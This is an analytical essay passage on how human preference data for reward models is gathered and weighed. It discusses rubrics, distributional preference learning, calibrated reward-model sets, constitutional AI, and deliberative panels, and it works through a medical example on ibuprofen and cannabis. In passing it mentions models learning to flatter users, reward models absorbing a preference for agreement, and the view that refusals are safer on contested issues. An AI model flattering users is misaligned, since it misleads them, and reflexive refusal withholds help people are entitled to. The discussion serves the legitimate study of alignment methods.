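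A *rubric* breaks a judgement into smaller questions. For each prompt, someone writes a list of criteria worth points, and a person or a language model decides which ones an output meets. A rubric for the question about US elections might give 4 points for stating that there are 538 electors, 4 for stating that a candidate needs 270, 2 for explaining what the Electoral College does, and 1 for plain language. The apology that suggests Google would get 1 point and the fluent reply with the wrong numbers would get 3, so the fluent reply would wrongly rank higher, as it did with the crowdworkers. Subtracting 4 points for each false figure would give the fluent reply −5 and put the apology first.

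The example shows how much depends on the rubric's author, who has to anticipate errors and decide how many points each is worth. Coyne discusses a related 2022 DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether replies broke specific rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. He classifies it as evidence because whether a reply breaks such a rule looks like an objective matter. Choosing the rule is different, because nothing in a reply shows that an assistant shouldn't offer financial advice. Rubrics and rules of this kind typically extend their authors' judgement about what matters and use annotators' judgements as evidence about whether an output complies.

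### Community standards

If 30% of a community would find a joke offensive, then the correct answer to how many people it offends is 30%. A majority label loses this information. With five randomly chosen annotators, the majority would label the joke inoffensive 84% of the time. A developer can instead train the reward model on the share of annotators who gave each answer. With five annotators, that share is typically off by about 20 percentage points, so the model has to learn from many similar jokes. The developer must also decide what share of offended people is too high, because the annotations don't determine that.

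Many datasets have only one anonymous judgement per pair, so there is no share to train on. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed *distributional preference learning* to find signs of disagreement in such data. Their reward model gives each output a range of possible scores, which represents how its value varies with hidden context such as the annotator's identity. In one version, the range is a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

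$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard normal curve up to that point. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each output. Training fits the means and spreads to the observed choices. An output that divides people will lose fairly often to weak rivals and win fairly often against strong ones, and the model can account for this by giving it a wide spread.

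The other version gives each output a probability distribution over several evenly spaced scores. Unlike a normal curve, this distribution can have two peaks, which might happen if half the annotators loved a reply and half hated it.

To summarise how much hidden context matters in a dataset, the researchers use

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within outputs}}$$

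A low value means that much of the variation comes from information the reward model doesn't have. This was tested on Bai and colleagues' comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The normal version gave 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both detected the mixture without any information about it. But 0.53 is the value for the combined data in the normal version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so a developer can't interpret one such figure without something to compare it with.

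A developer can also use the ranges to avoid divisive outputs. Suppose reply $A$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while reply $B$ has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. $B$ wins 54% of comparisons. If the developer ranks replies by the bottom 1% of their ranges, $A$ scores 0.53 and $B$ scores −3.45, so $A$ comes first by a long way. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this rule to the test in which reward models compare a safe reply with a harmful one:

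| Reward model, trained on both criteria | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, ranked by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probabilities, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate probabilities, ranked by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version roughly halves the ordinary model's rate of harmful choices but lowers accuracy by two points. Ranking by the bottom 1% makes sense for instructions that could lead to deaths, since one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. It would work poorly for jokes, because it favours answers that nobody could dislike. As with Zhang and colleagues' reward models, the cause of the spread also can't be determined from the spread itself.

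### Contested values

Some disagreements remain when everyone knows the facts and no shared convention settles the matter. Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate for these.

Coyne gives *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, as an example of authority. It models every annotator in a dataset, and the developer then specifies which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. Suppose 70% of group $X$ and 20% of group $Y$ would call a comment toxic. If $X$ makes up a tenth of the jury and $Y$ the rest, about 25% of jurors will call it toxic, but if $X$ makes up two thirds, about 53% will. The choice of jury can therefore change the verdict, and jury learning makes that choice visible. But if the developer picks the jury, she has kept the most important decision, and it is doubtful that the jurors have authority in Coyne's sense. The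 method also requires a record of who made each judgement.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that works without annotators' identities. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, and require the weights to match the split among annotators. If 70% of people prefer $A$ to $B$, reward models with a total weight of 70% should score $A$ higher. The set is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if

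$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer one output, $\hat p$ is the total weight of the reward models that agree with them, and the average is over prompts and pairs of outputs.

They prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so they approximate one by training a reward model on the observed shares, training the next on the remaining errors, readjusting the weights, and repeating.

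In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the observed vote shares more closely than any single ordering of the outputs could, and the gains levelled off at about six models. A single ordering has to treat a 70/30 split as 100/0, which gives a squared error of at least 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% for such a pair, so the result doesn't show that the new method predicts votes better than Bradley–Terry does. The result is still relevant to training, because training pushes a language model towards whichever output scores highest. In one dataset, the judgements came from AI models instead of people.

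A developer can train a separate language model on each reward model. The developer can then show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Random choice suits story-writing, but a user who asked twice about abortion might get opposite advice. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for highly contested or sensitive issues.

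A set of reward models can match how annotators split on every pair and still not represent real people. Suppose half of annotators rank three outputs $A, B, C$ and half rank them $C, B, A$. Every pair splits evenly, and $B$ is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly if the halves rank them $B, A, C$ and $C, A, B$, but then $A$ is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues accept that comparisons can't distinguish such cases. A calibrated set also represents annotators' mistakes as faithfully as their values. If 30% of annotators believe the same wrong figure for the number of electors, reward models with 30% of the weight should favour that figure.

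The researchers also want to exclude extreme viewpoints. They measure how often each reward model disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair, and call the model an outlier if this rate is too far above the lowest rate any reward model could achieve. They prove a limit on how much removing outliers can worsen calibration, but the limit is loose. If the original calibration error is $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and the cutoff is five times the lowest rate plus 0.06, outliers could have up to 25% of the weight, and the error after removing them could be as high as 0.068.

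Removing outliers can also remove a minority. Suppose 10% of people disagree with the other 90% on every pair. The majority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 10% of the time, so the cutoff is $5 \times 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.56$. The minority's reward model disagrees 90% of the time, so it is excluded. Real groups rarely disagree about everything, but someone still has to decide which unusual views to exclude as extreme and which to protect.

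### Matters of taste

On questions of style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, Coyne thinks a company may simply choose, because there is no correct answer and it has property rights in its product and a reputation to protect. Annotators can still help by reporting what customers like. But what a company wants can differ from what its users want. Ouyang and colleagues note that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible.

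Personalisation avoids choosing one style for everybody. The groupwise method from Brodkey and colleagues relies on information that chatbot accounts already hold, such as custom instructions and memory of earlier conversations. Adding more groups requires few extra comparisons, but small groups require many. For a group of 1% of users, matching the accuracy available for the whole population takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total. If group membership doesn't predict users' tastes, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a single policy for everyone.

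Personalisation is easiest to defend for features such as length and formality, where users can differ without anyone being mistaken. If a system also learns that a user likes being told she is right, it will flatter her. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small, partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

### Written constitutions

Some developers replace most human comparisons with written principles. In *constitutional AI*, a language model compares outputs using a list of principles that people have chosen, and these comparisons become the training data. The principles apply their writers' judgement to new outputs. But how the model applies a word such as "harmful" to a particular reply depends on its training on a vast amount of text by other people. When a principle is vague, the comparisons therefore depend heavily on how those people used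 its words, although nobody chose them for this purpose.

Coyne describes two variations of constitutional AI. In collective constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, so the model extends the group's judgement instead of the company's. In inverse constitutional AI, a language model works out principles from annotators' comparisons. This could expose bad habits that an ordinary reward model could learn without anybody noticing. For example, if annotators have favoured replies that agree with the user, "prefer the reply that agrees" may appear among the principles, and a developer can read and remove it.

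### One medical answer, three scores

Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the right role for each. Suppose an adult asks how much ibuprofen she can take in a day without a prescription, and whether cannabis might help her chronic back pain. The usual non-prescription limit is 1,200 milligrams. Reply $A$ is warm and discusses cannabis, but gives the limit as 2,400. Reply $B$ is warm and gives the right limit, but refuses to discuss cannabis. Reply $C$ gives the right limit and discusses cannabis, but is rather flat in tone.

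Annotators who don't know the limit may well prefer $A$, and a single reward model would learn to favour it. With separate questions, a check against a drug reference can settle the dose, and pharmacists can handle replies that software can't interpret. The company can set the tone, perhaps after asking users. A representative panel can decide whether the assistant should discuss cannabis in this way, while experts judge whether it reports the medical evidence correctly. Suppose the scores are as follows:

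| Reply | Dose | Tone | Handling of cannabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $B$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| $C$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Different people should score different aspects of a reply. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers' overall impression of a reply affected their judgement of its factual accuracy, so someone who enjoys $A$'s tone may judge the dose it recommends too generously. Collecting separate ratings costs more than collecting one overall rating, but Coyne cites evidence that they work better.

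A developer still has to combine the scores. With equal weights, $C$ wins with an average of 0.73, ahead of $B$ with 0.70 and $A$ with 0.53. If the dose has a weight of 0.1 and the other two have 0.45 each, $A$ wins with 0.72 despite giving twice the safe limit. The developer could reject any reply with the wrong dose, but would still have to choose between $B$ and $C$. $C$ wins if tone gets less than 57% of the remaining weight, and $B$ wins if it gets more.

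Coyne replies that every proposal faces this problem, because an overall comparison also weighs dose against tone, only less visibly. He is right, and visible weights are easier to criticise and correct, but that doesn't settle which weights the developer should use. He adds that she can ask about the weights, as about everything else, whether they should extend her own judgement, reflect evidence, or come from people with authority.

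Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights at different stages of development. They also argue that people should settle those weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody then has to choose the council's members and rules. Another procedure could make that choice, but somebody would have to choose that procedure too, so at some point a developer or a government has to make a decision and defend it. If $B$ and $C$ are on a par, there may also be no correct weight to discover, in which case the council's answer can't be evidence of one.

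### Records that help on either view

A developer doesn't need to decide whether realism is true before collecting better data. The same records are useful whether annotators are detecting facts about quality or expressing preferences:

| What to record | Use if comparisons measure quality | Use if comparisons express preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Who made each comparison, under a code name | Estimating how reliable each person is | Finding out whether the same people always lose |
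| Some pairs judged twice by the same person | Measuring random error | Separating lasting preferences from passing ones |
| Reasons for some choices | Finding false beliefs and irrelevant reasons | Finding preferences that depend on false beliefs |
| "Can't tell" and "no preference" as separate answers | Leaving out guesses | Leaving out people with no preference |
| The exact instructions | Knowing which standard people applied | Knowing which question people answered |

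The last row matters because labeling instructions change. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs as they learned what they wanted to measure, so a dataset built this way can contain answers to several slightly different questions. To save money, they also had just one contractor label most comparisons, which makes it hard to see where people disagree. Having several people judge even a small sample of pairs would help.

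Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters' answers are stable before combining them. They would exclude or give less weight to answers that reflect no preference, rewrite confusing questions, and treat preferences formed on the spot with caution. They would use only genuine preferences in methods that represent different viewpoints. The advice also makes sense on the view that rankings track quality, since an answer that depends on a question's wording is poor evidence of quality.

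These records have drawbacks. A file that links a person to hundreds of moral and political judgements could expose her even under a code name. Written reasons take time, and Wu's experiment with swapped replies showed that people sometimes give reasons for choices they didn't make. A developer could therefore collect reasons for only a sample of comparisons and treat them as clues.

### Choices that depend on what "better" means

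Suppose 80% of well-informed annotators think it acceptable to read a partner's messages after an affair, and 20% still think it wrong after a long discussion. A realist who thinks the 20% may have seen something the others missed has a reason to look for better judges, such as people who have thought carefully about privacy, and to give them more weight. On a response-dependent view, the developer first has to specify whose responses count and under what conditions. If the responses that count are this community's, she should report the 80/20 split.

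A relativist can accept an assistant that gives users from two cultures opposite moral advice, provided the advice fits each user's culture. Most realists would say that at least one user is getting bad advice, unless a relevant difference in the users' circumstances explains why the advice differs. Realists need not object to an assistant that explains what different people believe and why.

Coyne describes the choice between roles as largely a metaethical question, but the existence of a fact doesn't always rule out the authority role. He accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, yet he recommends giving a panel authority over whether an assistant should state it or decline to answer. He argues that a company's decision to stay silent about politics affects everybody and needs democratic support. A critic could respond that the panel might vote to withhold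 a plain truth. A developer who thinks assistants should always state such facts would have to keep the question from the panel, and would then be extending her own judgement.

### Panels that claim both accuracy and authority

A developer who is unsure whether a moral question has a correct answer may want a procedure that she could justify either way. Coyne finds a model in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where the political philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. A defendant can't escape a verdict merely by insisting that the jury was wrong, but people would have little reason to obey a jury that did no better than a coin toss.

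A panel that decides how an assistant should discuss cannabis could work similarly. A random sample of the public would hear from doctors and patients, then vote. If there is a correct answer, the testimony makes the panel more likely to find it. If there isn't, the decision still comes from a representative group that understood the question.

Accuracy and representativeness can still conflict. If the developer tests 100 randomly chosen people on the medical facts and dismisses the 40 who do worst, the remaining 60 may be more accurate, but they no longer represent the public. Teaching all 100 the facts keeps the group representative, though whoever chooses the teachers can influence the result. Coyne adds that members may feel torn between seeking the truth and speaking for people like themselves. The developer can ease this tension by asking members separately what they believe the evidence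 shows and what they think the assistant should be allowed to say, then checking their answers about the evidence against the medical literature.
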